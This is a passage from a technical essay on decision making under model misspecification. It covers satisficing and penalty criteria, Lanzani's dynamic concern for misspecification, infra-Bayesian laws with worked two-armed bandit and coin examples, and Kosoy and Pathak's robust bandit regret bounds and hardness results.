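The two approaches are closely related because, if $\Delta$ is relative entropy from the set $C$, the constraint requires $V$, calculated with $\lambda = k$, to be at least $\tau$. A player who follows Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues fixes $\lambda$ and maximises the value, while a satisficing player fixes the value she wants and looks for the option that reaches it with the lowest $\lambda$. For arm 2 and a target of 0.25, that $\lambda$ is about 0.68, the same value at which the first player was indifferent between the arm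 and the button.

Long and colleagues contrast satisficing with planning for the worst case over a ball of fixed radius, which limits losses inside the ball but not beyond it. In their stocking example, ten warehouses may each face demand for up to 100 units, and stock costs 1 per unit in advance or 2 per unit in an emergency. A planner who guards only against total demand of up to 400 orders nothing in advance, because the worst case puts all the demand at four warehouses and leaves stock at the other six unused. Her cost is at most 800 if total demand stays within that limit. A satisficing planner with a budget of 500, who measures distance by total demand, puts 50 units in each warehouse. If four warehouses need 100 units each and the rest need none, she pays 900 and the first planner pays 800. If all ten need 100 units, she pays 1,500 and the first planner pays 2,000.

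Long and colleagues also report better results on fresh data in simulated portfolio and stocking problems. It is less clear how much the method differs in general from ordinary robust optimisation. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, every satisficing solution is also a worst-case solution for some radius. One condition is that the cost is strictly concave in the uncertain quantity. The stocking cost does not meet this condition, and neither does a plain expected value, which is linear in the distribution. The statistical support is also thin. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) argues that, in the first published guarantee for satisficing solutions under changed conditions, a higher cost target loosens the bound without a certified gain in robustness.

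### Learning while in doubt

The player who uses the penalty with a fixed set values arm 2 at 0.291 before the first pull, and still does after it has paid out on 600 of 1,000 pulls. Lanzani (2022) called such criteria "ill-suited for dynamic learning" in an early draft of *The Dynamics of Misspecification Fear*. A worst-case rule over several models doesn't assign them probabilities that evidence could shift, so data matter only if they rule a model out altogether. If there is only one reference model, there is nothing to revise. The player could redraw her set from the data, but the criterion doesn't specify how.

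Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, answers with a rule that learns in two ways. The agent has a prior over the structured models and updates it by Bayes' rule. She values an action at the average, over these models, of its penalised worst case, as in the upper right entry of the table for arm 2. Her concern for misspecification, $\kappa = 1/\lambda$, also changes with experience. After $t$ rounds it is

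$$\kappa_t = \frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\text{best likelihood among the unstructured models}}{\text{best likelihood among the structured models}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If some structured model explains the data almost as well as anything could, the concern fades. If the structured models keep failing, it settles at the relative entropy between the truth and the best of them, divided by $c$.

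Lanzani's coin example shows why a Bayesian needs this. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Her two models give heads a probability of 0.9 and 0.4, and the true probability is 0.6. The 0.4 model fits better, so an ordinary Bayesian comes to believe it, bets on tails and loses 0.2 per flip on average, while staying out would lose nothing. A maximin agent with the same two models stays out, but she would also stay out forever if the true probability were 0.9 and betting on heads would earn 0.8 per flip on average.

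Under Lanzani's rule, the agent also comes to favour the model with 0.4, but that model never fits the flips well, and her concern $\kappa$ approaches 0.081/$c$. She prefers not to bet on tails once $\kappa$ exceeds $\ln 1.5$ (about 0.405), so she stays out in the long run if $c$ is below 0.2. If the coin had landed heads with probability 0.4, her concern would have faded and she would have earned 0.2 per flip by betting on tails. With $c$ above 0.2, however, she keeps losing on the original coin, just as the Bayesian does.

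Lanzani proves that for a broad class of decision problems, some $c$ gives the agent both kinds of protection. Her long-run average payoff comes within any chosen margin of what she could secure against every possible outcome and, if her models are nearly right, within that margin of the best achievable. In some problems, any rule in which concern grows systematically faster or slower than the average log-likelihood ratio loses one of these guarantees. These guarantees are a good answer to the objection that doubt prevents learning, but no single value of $c$ works for every problem.

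The protection is also weaker than it may sound. In the two-arm game, the most the agent can guarantee is a payoff of 0, and the theorem doesn't cover that game. It requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does, but pulling arm 2 reveals nothing about arm 1. It also assumes that each action has a fixed distribution of outcomes, which rules out a mechanism that resets the arms. Finally, a guarantee about the long-run average doesn't help an engineer whose machine is destroyed by the first failure.

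The agent's behaviour may also never settle down. In Lanzani's model of monetary policy, a central bank understands the effects of a conservative policy well, so its concern about misspecification falls while it follows one. It then tries an aggressive policy, which makes inflation more variable than its models allow. Its concern rises, and it returns to the conservative policy.

### What the player still has to choose

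All of these rules still require judgement about the edge of the set. A player who uses a penalty must choose $\lambda$, which has the same units as the payoff. If she counts her winnings in cents instead of dollars, she must multiply $\lambda$ by a hundred to make the same choices. Using a target or Lanzani's $c$ replaces $\lambda$ with another number. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a measure of how much a person fears misspecification, so two people with the same models and data may reasonably use different values.

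She must also choose the measure of distance. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider a penalty based on squared differences in probability. An option's value is then usually its mean minus its variance divided by $2\lambda$, again under the worst model. At $\lambda = 1$, arm 2 is worth 0.28, slightly less than under relative entropy, but the bound at a true rate of 0.1 is higher, at about 0.093. The choice matters far more for the thermometer that is off by 0.01 degrees, where the relative entropy is infinite and the bound on the expected payoff is minus infinity, while the Kantorovich distance is only 0.01.

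The range of possible outcomes matters most when every structured model leaves something out. Suppose arm 2 pays its lowest permitted rate in nine pulls out of ten and takes 5 from the player in the tenth. Her true average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.14. If no structured model includes such a loss, relative entropy rules it out, as it did the engineer's unobserved fires, and she still values the arm at 0.291 with $\lambda = 1$. This follows from one of the axioms, which requires her to be indifferent between two options if they are certain to pay the same under every structured model. Long and colleagues prefer the Kantorovich metric partly because it can cover outcomes that have never occurred, but it covers only those the player has included in the range. With rewards between 0 and 1, arm 2's fragility for a target of 0.5 was 0.83. Extending the range down to −5 raises it to 0.98, but she can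 do that only if she has considered that the machine might take money from her.

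## The infra-Bayesian reply: many partial hypotheses instead of one set

A player who uses a penalty or a target still starts from one set of models, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner starts from many. Each of her hypotheses is a credal set that describes part of the environment and leaves the rest open, and she learns from experience which of them she can rely on. Vanessa Kosoy pointed to this feature in her reply to the reader who raised the boundary objection.

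### Why a learner cannot hold an exact model of its world

A learner can use only hypotheses that it can compute, and it needs some computing power left over to compare them. Each hypothesis is therefore cheaper to compute than the learner itself. But the real world contains the learner, along with everything else, so no hypothesis that the learner can use describes the whole world exactly. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, conclude that realizability is usually only a toy assumption. (Alex Appel and Kosoy published the essay under these names in 2020.)

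Kosoy gave a second argument in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. If an agent had a perfect model of itself, it could look up its own next action and then do the opposite, which would make the model wrong.

Agents of equal power create a similar problem for each other. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. Alice looks for a strategy that does well against everything in the class. The strategy she finds may lie outside the class, and if she adopts it, Bob's assumption about her is false. Nobody has found a general and natural class that contains its own good learners. The best progress so far uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let agents model each other consistently. Kosoy told Filan that this approach is fragile because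 the agents must agree beforehand on the kind of oracle and prior.

One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner needs to be able to compute the truth. In the reader's example, an unknown function takes a network of points and returns a number. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links between them, and the learner must find out which. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. Yet the learner can identify the function by asking about a single network of $n$ points that are all linked to each other, because the first function returns $n$ and the second returns 1. Kosoy accepted the example but considered such cases contrived. She thought it extremely implausible that people could specify a class that a learner can feasibly learn and that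 also contains an exact description of the universe. She did not prove this, but it is hard to dispute for a learner in the physical world.

A Bayesian forecaster keeps one useful guarantee even if all her hypotheses are false. Let $w_i$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $P_i$, and let $M$ be the average of all her hypotheses with these weights. Then $M$ gives any data $x$ a probability of at least $w_i P_i(x)$, so

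$$-\ln M(x) \;\le\; -\ln P_i(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The left-hand side is her total error, measured by the logarithmic score. However much data she sees, it exceeds the error of any one hypothesis by at most a constant, which is about 4.6 for a hypothesis with weight 0.01. Agents that act have no such guarantee. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the existing optimality results for the actions of AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, require realizability. The bound on forecasts covers only what actually happened, but an agent choosing between two arms also needs to know what reward the other arm would have given.

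### What a law leaves open

A law is a hypothesis that constrains some features of the environment and leaves the rest to an adversary, whom infra-Bayesians call Murphy. Kosoy's standard example treats the world as an endless sequence of bits $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The corresponding credal set is

$$C_{\text{even}} = \{P : P(x_2 = x_4 = x_6 = \cdots = 0) = 1\}.$$

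The set is convex, because an average of two distributions that both make the even bits 0 also makes them 0. Its members can disagree completely about the odd bits, which may be tosses of a fair coin under one member, the binary digits of pi under another, and a sequence no computer could produce under a third. A bet that pays 1 if the next bit is 0 therefore has a lower expectation of 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones. A bet on 1 at an odd position also has a lower expectation of 0. An agent who holds only this law should pay almost 1 for the bet on an even bit and nothing for either bet on an odd one.

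A Bayesian with computable hypotheses cannot leave the odd bits open, because any average of her hypotheses gives a definite forecast for them. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent has a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. All her hypotheses are simple, so she gives this false claim probability one.

A law can also connect one bit with another, and such a law would have helped the bettor who lost thirty-two times in a row on the doubling coin sequence. After the first flip, every run in that sequence begins at an even-numbered flip and has an even length, so each odd-numbered flip from the third onwards matches the flip before it. A law that requires only this match is true of the sequence, although no biased-coin hypothesis is. The run of thirty-two tails begins at the thirty-second flip. An agent who uses this law bets that each odd-numbered flip in the run will match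 the one before it, and she wins all sixteen bets. She doesn't bet on the even-numbered flips because the law doesn't constrain them.

If the agent's actions matter, a law has to specify what each action may lead to. In the game that Kosoy and Pathak study, a hypothesis $h$ assigns to each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. Each round, the player picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution in that arm's set, and the player sees an outcome drawn from it. If $r$ is the reward, someone who knew the law could guarantee herself a mean per round of

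$$V_h = \max_x \; \min_{P \in h(x)} E_P[r].$$

The intervals in the original two-arm game amount to one law of this kind, with a value of 0.4.

### Why not average over the open part

A Bayesian might accept the law about the even bits and treat the odd ones as tosses of a fair coin. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the credal set like this. She answered that any average brings the agent back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees generally hold only for environments that match something in the prior. If only a third of the odd bits are ones, the fair-coin model is wrong, but the true distribution is still in the credal set, so the worst-case guarantee holds.

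Kosoy added that a wrong model of the odd bits can also stop a Bayesian from learning about the even ones. Suppose a learner gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits come from a fair coin. Under the second, each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. In fact, every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. Each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the second. After twenty pairs, the learner considers the second hypothesis nearly 1,500 times as probable as the first. She is almost certain that each even bit has probability 0.2 of being 1, though she has never seen an even bit that was 1. The law about the even bits avoids this error because no odd bit can be evidence against it.

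Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that one Bayesian method does learn to predict the zeros, whatever the odd bits are. The method is a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised forecaster that considers every computable hypothesis. But no computer can run it, so the result is little help to a learner with limited resources.

### A bet against a predictor

The betting example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how a bettor can lose money by relying on a precise forecast of another agent. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. A predictor called Omega can foresee the answers and how the bettor would bet on each question, and it chooses which question to ask. The bettor can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

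Bob is a Bayesian. He has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet doesn't influence the answer. Whatever his distribution is, when he hears the question he must consider either yes or no at least 50 per cent likely. By his own reckoning, a bet on the likelier answer is then worth at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.05,$$

so he bets. But Omega knows how he would answer each question, and he would be right about both in only one case in four. In the other three cases Omega asks a question that he gets wrong. His true expected payoff is

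$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.1 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = -0.475.$$

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair beforehand but guarantee a loss. Bob still wins about one round in four, though, so his loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega chooses the question. In one of these distributions, Omega asks the second question whenever only the first answer is yes, and the first whenever only the second is yes. Under that distribution, betting yes on both questions is worth −0.475. Each of the other three ways of betting on both questions does equally badly under some distribution in the set. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

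Bob could avoid the loss by giving up his causal assumption and allowing that an answer tends to be wrong because he bets on it, which Gelb regards as an odd view of the world. He could also avoid it by tossing a coin to choose each bet, if Omega couldn't foresee the toss. He would then be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and win 0.05 on average. But his own distribution gives him no reason to toss the coin, because he expects betting on the likelier answer to do at least as well. Ingrid would have a reason, because betting by a private coin has a lower expectation of 0.05. So she is right to refuse to bet only if Omega can foresee her randomness too. Diffractor and Vanessa do not take private randomness for granted, because a real random number generator may be biased or insecure.

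If Omega is harmless and picks the question at random, Ingrid gives up 0.05 per round by declining. With only this credal set, she has no reason to place a few bets to find out whether Omega is harmless. She would have a reason if she also held a second law, under which Omega's choice does not depend on the answers.

### Three laws for one machine

Suppose a player of the two-armed machine believes that arm 1 pays with a probability of at least 0.1 in every round, but is unsure about arm 2. She can use three laws together, all with this lower limit for arm 1 but each with a different lower limit for arm 2.

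| Law | Lower limit for arm 2 | Best arm under the law | Guaranteed mean per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.4 | Arm 2 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.2 | Arm 2 | 0.2 |
| Weak | 0 | Arm 1 | 0.1 |

If arm 2's true rate is 0.25, the strong law is false, but the middle law is true and supports a guarantee of 0.2. A player who had relied only on the strong law would have expected at least 0.4 and had no other guarantee. If she had instead pooled all three sets and taken the worst case, she would be left with the weak law and would pull arm 1 forever, with a guarantee of 0.1.

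A player with several laws can be optimistic about which law holds while staying pessimistic within each law. Kosoy and Pathak's simplest algorithm does both. It starts with a narrow guess about the average outcomes each arm can produce, widens the guess when the data require it, and otherwise pulls the arm with the best worst case.

Similarly, the player acts on the strong law until the data refute it. She can use the running test described earlier, which halves her score when arm 2 gives a reward and multiplies it by 4/3 when it does not. If the true rate is 0.25, the score takes a little over seventy rounds on average to reach 20, and she then falls back on the middle law. That law also favours arm 2, so she keeps pulling it but now counts on a rate of only 0.2.

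If the true rate is 0.05, the evidence also changes which arm she chooses. A similar test for the middle law, with 9/8 in place of 4/3, rejects it after about forty rounds. By then she has usually rejected the strong law too, so she moves to arm 1. If arm 1's reward rate is 0.1, she earns about 2 less over those forty rounds than if she had pulled it from the start. From then on she earns twice as much per round as a player who never gives up the strong law.

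She does not have to find out exactly which laws are true. The strong and middle laws would be false if the mechanism could lower arm 2's rate to 0, but it might still keep the rate at 0.45. She would then keep pulling arm 2 and collecting 0.45 per round, and her mistake about the law would not reduce her reward. Kosoy and Pathak note that their learner can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses.

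### What the prior over laws does

In the full theory, the agent also gives each law a prior weight and values a plan at the weighted average of its lower expectations. If the strong, middle and weak laws have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the plan of always pulling arm 2 is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.26.$$

She can't rely on 0.26 as a worst case, since the arm pays only 0.25. The player who put probabilities on the widths of her intervals had the same problem. But the infra-Bayesian guarantee does not depend on this average. It applies to each true law in the class separately, and in the long run she should average at least what that law guarantees. Theorems on infra-Bayesian regret prove this for particular classes, under further assumptions. The weights affect how much she may lose while she is learning.

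Kosoy explained to Filan that one can merge the prior and the laws into a single credal set by taking one distribution from each law and averaging them with the prior weights. The agent then has a single boundary, but the truth no longer has to lie inside it. Every member of the merged set gives arm 2 a rate of at least 0.26 in the first round, so a machine with a constant rate of 0.25 is outside. However, the true process belongs to both the middle and the weak law, so the merged set contains an average that gives the truth a weight of 0.5 and some distribution from the strong law the remaining 0.5. This is the infra-Bayesian counterpart of a grain of truth, and it requires only that some law with a positive weight contain the true process.

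### The law that is always true

All three of the player's laws are false if arm 1's rate falls below 0.1. To guard against this, she can add the ignorance law, which permits everything and is therefore true in every possible world. Kosoy and Pathak still assume that the learner's known class contains a true hypothesis, but any class that includes the ignorance law satisfies that assumption.

The ignorance law guarantees only the worst possible outcome, which is a mean of 0 on this machine. The player had the same guarantee when she widened both her intervals to run from 0 to 1. If no other law is true, any strategy meets the guarantee, including always pulling the worse arm.

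With the ignorance law in the class, the question is no longer whether any hypothesis is true but how informative the best true one is. For a class $H$ of laws and a true world $P^*$, a successful learner's long-run guarantee per round is

$$G(P^*) = \max\{V_h : h \in H \text{ and } h \text{ is true of } P^*\}.$$

For the player's four laws, this gives:

| True rate of arm 1 | True rate of arm 2 | True laws | Guarantee |
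|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | All four | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | Middle, weak, ignorance | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Weak, ignorance | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Ignorance | 0 |

In the last row, arm 2 gives a high reward, but the strong law is false because it also includes the limit on arm 1. The player could restore the guarantee of 0.4 by adding a law about arm 2 alone. A law should therefore leave out any constraint that its guarantee doesn't need.

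Splitting laws up can also lose information. For example, under one law arm 1 pays with a probability of at least 0.4 in odd-numbered rounds, and under another arm 2 does so in even-numbered rounds. Each law leaves everything else open, so each guarantees an average of only 0.2. If both are true, a player who combines them can alternate between the arms and guarantee 0.4. Combining the laws means taking the intersection of their credal sets, which Kosoy compared to a logical "and" in her interview with Filan. But the formula for $G$ counts the combined law only if it is in the class, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, reaching more than a million for twenty separate laws.

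### Simple and cheap properties

In the 2020 discussion, Kosoy also said that her reply still assumes something, but only that the universe has some "simple and cheap properties that can be exploited", where "cheap" means easy to compute. People sometimes defend Solomonoff induction by arguing that we live in a simple universe. She objected that a simple universe could not contain Solomonoff induction, because no computer can run it. A more limited version could exist, but justifying it would require the whole universe to be both simple and easy to compute, which she considered false.

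This is a much weaker premise than realizability. A world with uncomputable odd bits can satisfy it if the even bits are always 0. But it is still an assumption about the world and the agent's place in it. An agent whose reward depends only on the odd bits cannot exploit the zeros, even though their pattern is simple and takes little compute to predict.

The reply also means that the modeller doesn't have to fix the whole boundary in advance. The player could include a law for every lower limit on arm 2 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The best true law would then have a limit less than 0.01 below the arm's lowest rate, and she could use the results to decide how far to lower her limit. The boundary objection depends on the assumption that modellers draw the boundary from the same evidence they would have used to choose a single distribution, but here evidence that arrives during play helps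 to draw it.

She has still chosen which kinds of law to include. Suppose arm 2 pays with probability 0.8 in even-numbered rounds and never in odd-numbered ones. Every law that gives arm 2 a positive lower limit for all rounds is false, so the best guarantee in her class is the 0.1 from arm 1. With a law that treated odd and even rounds separately, she could pull arm 1 in odd rounds and arm 2 in even ones, for a guaranteed average of (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. She may earn more than 0.1 without that law, but she has no guarantee of it. The objection that modellers leave out what they overlook still applies, but now to the kinds of pattern they consider rather than to the exact limits.

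A designer might not have to list every law by hand. She could start with detailed hypotheses that take too much computation to use, and replace each with a law that follows from it and takes little computation. But she would still have to decide which details to drop.

Computation also limits which hypotheses a designer can include. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and the match between arms and sets comes from a known class of hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learning algorithm for a special case, in which each hypothesis is a fixed number of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm exists for them. The designer may therefore have to leave out a more informative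 hypothesis because the agent could not learn the larger class in a reasonable time.

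## What infra-Bayesian regret bounds prove and assume

A learner with many laws loses reward while she finds out which of them she can rely on. Infra-Bayesian regret measures how far she falls short of the best worst-case value she could have achieved had she known the true law from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the learner gets what the true law guarantees. The infra-Bayesian reply to the boundary objection relies on theorems that bound regret in this way, and these theorems have their own assumptions.

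### The robust bandit game

The simplest setting for these theorems is the robust bandit, the game that Kosoy and Pathak study and that Kosoy's 2024 thesis calls an imprecise bandit. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the class $H$ of hypotheses, the reward function $r$ and the number of rounds $T$. Before play begins, an adversary secretly picks a hypothesis $h^*$ from $H$. In each round $t$, the learner picks an arm $x_t$, the adversary picks any distribution in that arm's credal set $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and collects the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

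The adversary can react to everything that has happened so far, including the arm the learner has just picked. It only has to stay inside the set. If $V^*$ is the mean per round that someone who knew $h^*$ could guarantee, the regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right].$$

For the two-armed machine with its original intervals, $V^*$ is 0.4, so the benchmark for 10,000 rounds is 4,000. A learner with expected earnings of 3,900 has a regret of 100, or 0.01 per round.

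The main theorems bound regret by a constant times $\sqrt{T}$, sometimes with extra logarithmic factors. If the constant were 5 and there were no such factors, a learner at this machine could count on the following:

| Rounds | Benchmark | Largest regret | Guaranteed mean per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 0.395 |

The bound guarantees nothing useful in a short game and almost the full 0.4 in a very long one.

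### A modest benchmark

A learner can have zero regret by this definition and still do worse than she could have. For example, when the arms give a reward with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the maximin player has no regret, although she gives up 0.3 per round by avoiding arm 1. Her regret is negative if arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.6, because she then beats the benchmark by 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Kosoy describes this weaker notion of regret as what one accepts in return for assuming less about the environment.

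A learner could not meet a much stronger benchmark. Suppose the mechanism tosses a fair coin before each round and sets the probabilities for arms 1 and 2 to either 0.7 and 0.4 or 0.3 and 0.8. Someone who saw each toss would average 0.75 per round. A learner who can't see it averages at most 0.6, by always pulling arm 2, so she would fall short by at least 0.15 per round however long she played.

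An intermediate benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight. Exp3, a standard algorithm that picks arms at random and favours those that have given high rewards, keeps the shortfall against that arm to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Kosoy and Pathak note that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to the problem of keeping this shortfall small, because a true law applies in every round, so the arm that is best under that law would have earned at least $V^*$ per round on average. A player at the two-armed machine therefore doesn't need a class of laws. If the adversary cannot foresee her random choices, she can run Exp3 and earn in the long run at least what any true law guarantees for a single arm.

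But Exp3's regret also grows with the square root of the number of arms, so it is no help when there are infinitely many. In bandit problems, that is where a class of laws is most useful. (It can help with finitely many arms too. Kosoy proves that regret grows only logarithmically for some classes in which a suitable gap separates the hypotheses.)

### Linear laws

Kosoy's main theorem allows infinitely many arms if each law restricts only the average outcome, using linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on a limited number of unknown parameters. The adversary controls everything else, including the shape of the distribution around its average.

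Her example is a city with two intersections. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. An arm is a setting of the traffic lights, and the reward is minus the total waiting time. The law fixes the average number of trips on the crossing road and the average combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. Residents may divide that combined number in any way and may change their habits abruptly when the lights change.

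Suppose there are 0.6 leisure trips and 0.3 trips on the crossing road, on a scale where 1 is the most a road can have. A driver who meets a light that is red for $r$ seconds and green for $g$ waits on average

$$\frac{r}{g+r} \times \frac{r}{2} = \frac{r^2}{2(g+r)}$$

seconds. If every light is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, that is 7.5 seconds per intersection. The total wait is then 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 15 = 9, wherever the residents go. Now suppose the city gives beach traffic 40 seconds of green and 20 of red, and cinema traffic the reverse. The total falls to 7 if everyone goes to the beach, but it rises to 13 if everyone goes to the cinema. Under this law the equal setting has the better worst case, and the city can know this without predicting where people will go.

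The city doesn't know the two averages at first. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of laws that are still consistent with the data and acts on the one that promises the highest guarantee. It repeats that law's best arm until the average outcome has narrowed the set enough, and then chooses again. Her bound on its regret after $N$ rounds is

$$\tilde{O}\left(R\,S^{-1} D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C\right),$$

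where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the parameter space and $D_W$ the number of equations. $C$ is the range of the reward, $R$ measures the size of the parameters, and $S$ measures how squarely the equations cut through the set of outcomes. The number of arms does not appear, because the algorithm only ever plays arms that are best under some law. Doubling the dimension of the parameter space, however, quadruples the bound.

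The restriction to equations matters because, according to Kosoy, simple classes in which each law is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The three laws for the two-armed machine were inequalities, such as a probability of at least 0.4 for arm 2. Exp3 covers that machine because it has only two arms, but a player with infinitely many arms and similar laws could not rely on either method.

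### A learner that runs in reasonable time

The thesis gives no bound on how long its algorithm takes to compute each move. Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $T$, but it also requires the set of arms and the set of outcomes each to be a ball and the reward to be linear in both. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the square root in this setting, because the setting includes the stochastic linear bandit, which has a known lower bound of that order.

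The algorithm works with points of the form $(1, x, y)$, which combine an arm with an average outcome. The points that a law permits lie in a flat subspace $\mathcal{L}$. The learner doesn't know $\mathcal{L}$, so she approximates it by an ellipsoid that starts small and grows. In the simpler version of the algorithm, she divides the game into blocks of $n$ rounds and does the following in each block:

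1. For every arm, she works out which average outcomes lie inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has none, she plays it to find out more.
2. Otherwise she plays the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best.
3. After $n$ rounds she averages the outcomes. If the result lies outside the ellipsoid, she enlarges the ellipsoid to take it in.

A small ellipsoid contains few bad outcomes, so the learner's early estimates of each arm's worst case tend to be too high. This optimism adds little regret. When a block's average falls inside the ellipsoid, she has earned at least as much as she expected, which is close to $V^*$ or better. When the average falls outside, she may have earned much less, but the ellipsoid's volume then grows by at least a constant factor, which can happen only about $\log n$ times. Noise in the averages limits the useful length of a block. The best length is about $T^{2/3}$,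 which gives regret of the same order, or about 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The better version brings this down to about 1,000. It scores each arm by

$$\min_{y} \big[\, r(x,y) + \lambda\, p(x,y) \,\big],$$

where $y$ ranges over all outcomes and $p(x,y)$ measures how far the point lies from the centre of the ellipsoid, relative to the ellipsoid's width in that direction. This is much like the economists' penalty for distance from a set of models, since an outcome outside the learner's guess still counts, but at a price. She can also stop a block as soon as its outcomes have strayed too far, and doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of rounds. The total regret is then roughly $\lambda \log T + T/\lambda$, and setting $\lambda$ to $\sqrt{T}$ balances the two terms. (Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that they gave their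 accumulated notes.)

The rate gives little indication of how soon the guarantee becomes useful. In the easiest case, the arm and the outcome are single numbers between −1 and 1, and the reward is the outcome. Even then, the explicit bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about thirteen billion rounds. The learner may do far better in practice, because the proof was designed to establish the rate, not to give good constants. But an engineer could not use the bound to certify a machine that runs ten thousand missions.

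Kosoy and Pathak proved that slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. One version replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. This seriously limits the fast algorithm, because a finite list of outcomes is the most ordinary case. Another version lets the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In both versions, even a player who knew the true law could not find its best arm quickly. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm under a known law is easy but learning the law is hard. Kosoy's traffic problem is also outside the fast algorithm's special case, because its arms and outcomes form boxes and its reward is not linear in the arm.

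### The ground truth hypothesis

Kosoy and Pathak present robust bandits as a way to learn when the environment is not in the learner's hypothesis class, but they still assume a known hypothesis class that "contains a ground truth hypothesis". These claims are consistent because the ground truth hypothesis does not have to describe the environment exactly. Its credal sets only have to contain every distribution that the environment produces, so the theorems still assume a weaker form of realizability.

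In an online discussion of these definitions, a reader asked what could justify a probability distribution over laws if the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. One of the theory's developers agreed that the truth lies outside, but replied that the space probably contains an informative law that is a coarsening of the truth, meaning a less detailed description that is still correct. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but "probably" is a judgement about the world and the designer's choice of laws, and no regret bound supports it.

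The same reader had first asked why anyone would average over laws and then take the worst case within each. The developer pointed out that the published theorems mostly do not average, and bound the regret for every law in the class. Averaging lets a learner take longer over complicated laws by giving them less weight. Let $w_i$ be the prior weight of law $i$, and let $\rho_i$ be the learner's worst-case shortfall per round if that law is true. A bound on the average then implies a bound for each law:

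$$\sum_i w_i\, \rho_i \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho_i \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w_i}.$$

If the average shortfall is 0.001, a law with weight 0.5 has a shortfall of at most 0.002, but a law with weight 0.01 could have a shortfall of 0.1, and the average doesn't limit the shortfall of a law with zero weight.

In Kosoy and Pathak's special case, the premise that some hypothesis is true is easier to satisfy than their wording suggests. Their class includes the ignorance law, whose coefficients are all zero and which therefore imposes no restriction. As long as outcomes stay inside the ball and the reward function is correct, some hypothesis in the class is true, though perhaps not an informative one. Kosoy's 2024 theorem requires every law in a class to impose the same number of independent equations. If that number is above zero, the class excludes the ignorance law. Every law in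 the class can then be false, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Laws that barely touch the possible outcomes

The number $S$ in Kosoy's bound rules out another kind of law. Suppose an outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, the reward is the point's horizontal coordinate, and the law requires the average outcome to lie on a given horizontal line. If the line passes through the centre, the worst permitted reward is −1. Moving the line up by 0.01 changes this to −0.99995, so a learner who has the line slightly wrong is hardly affected.

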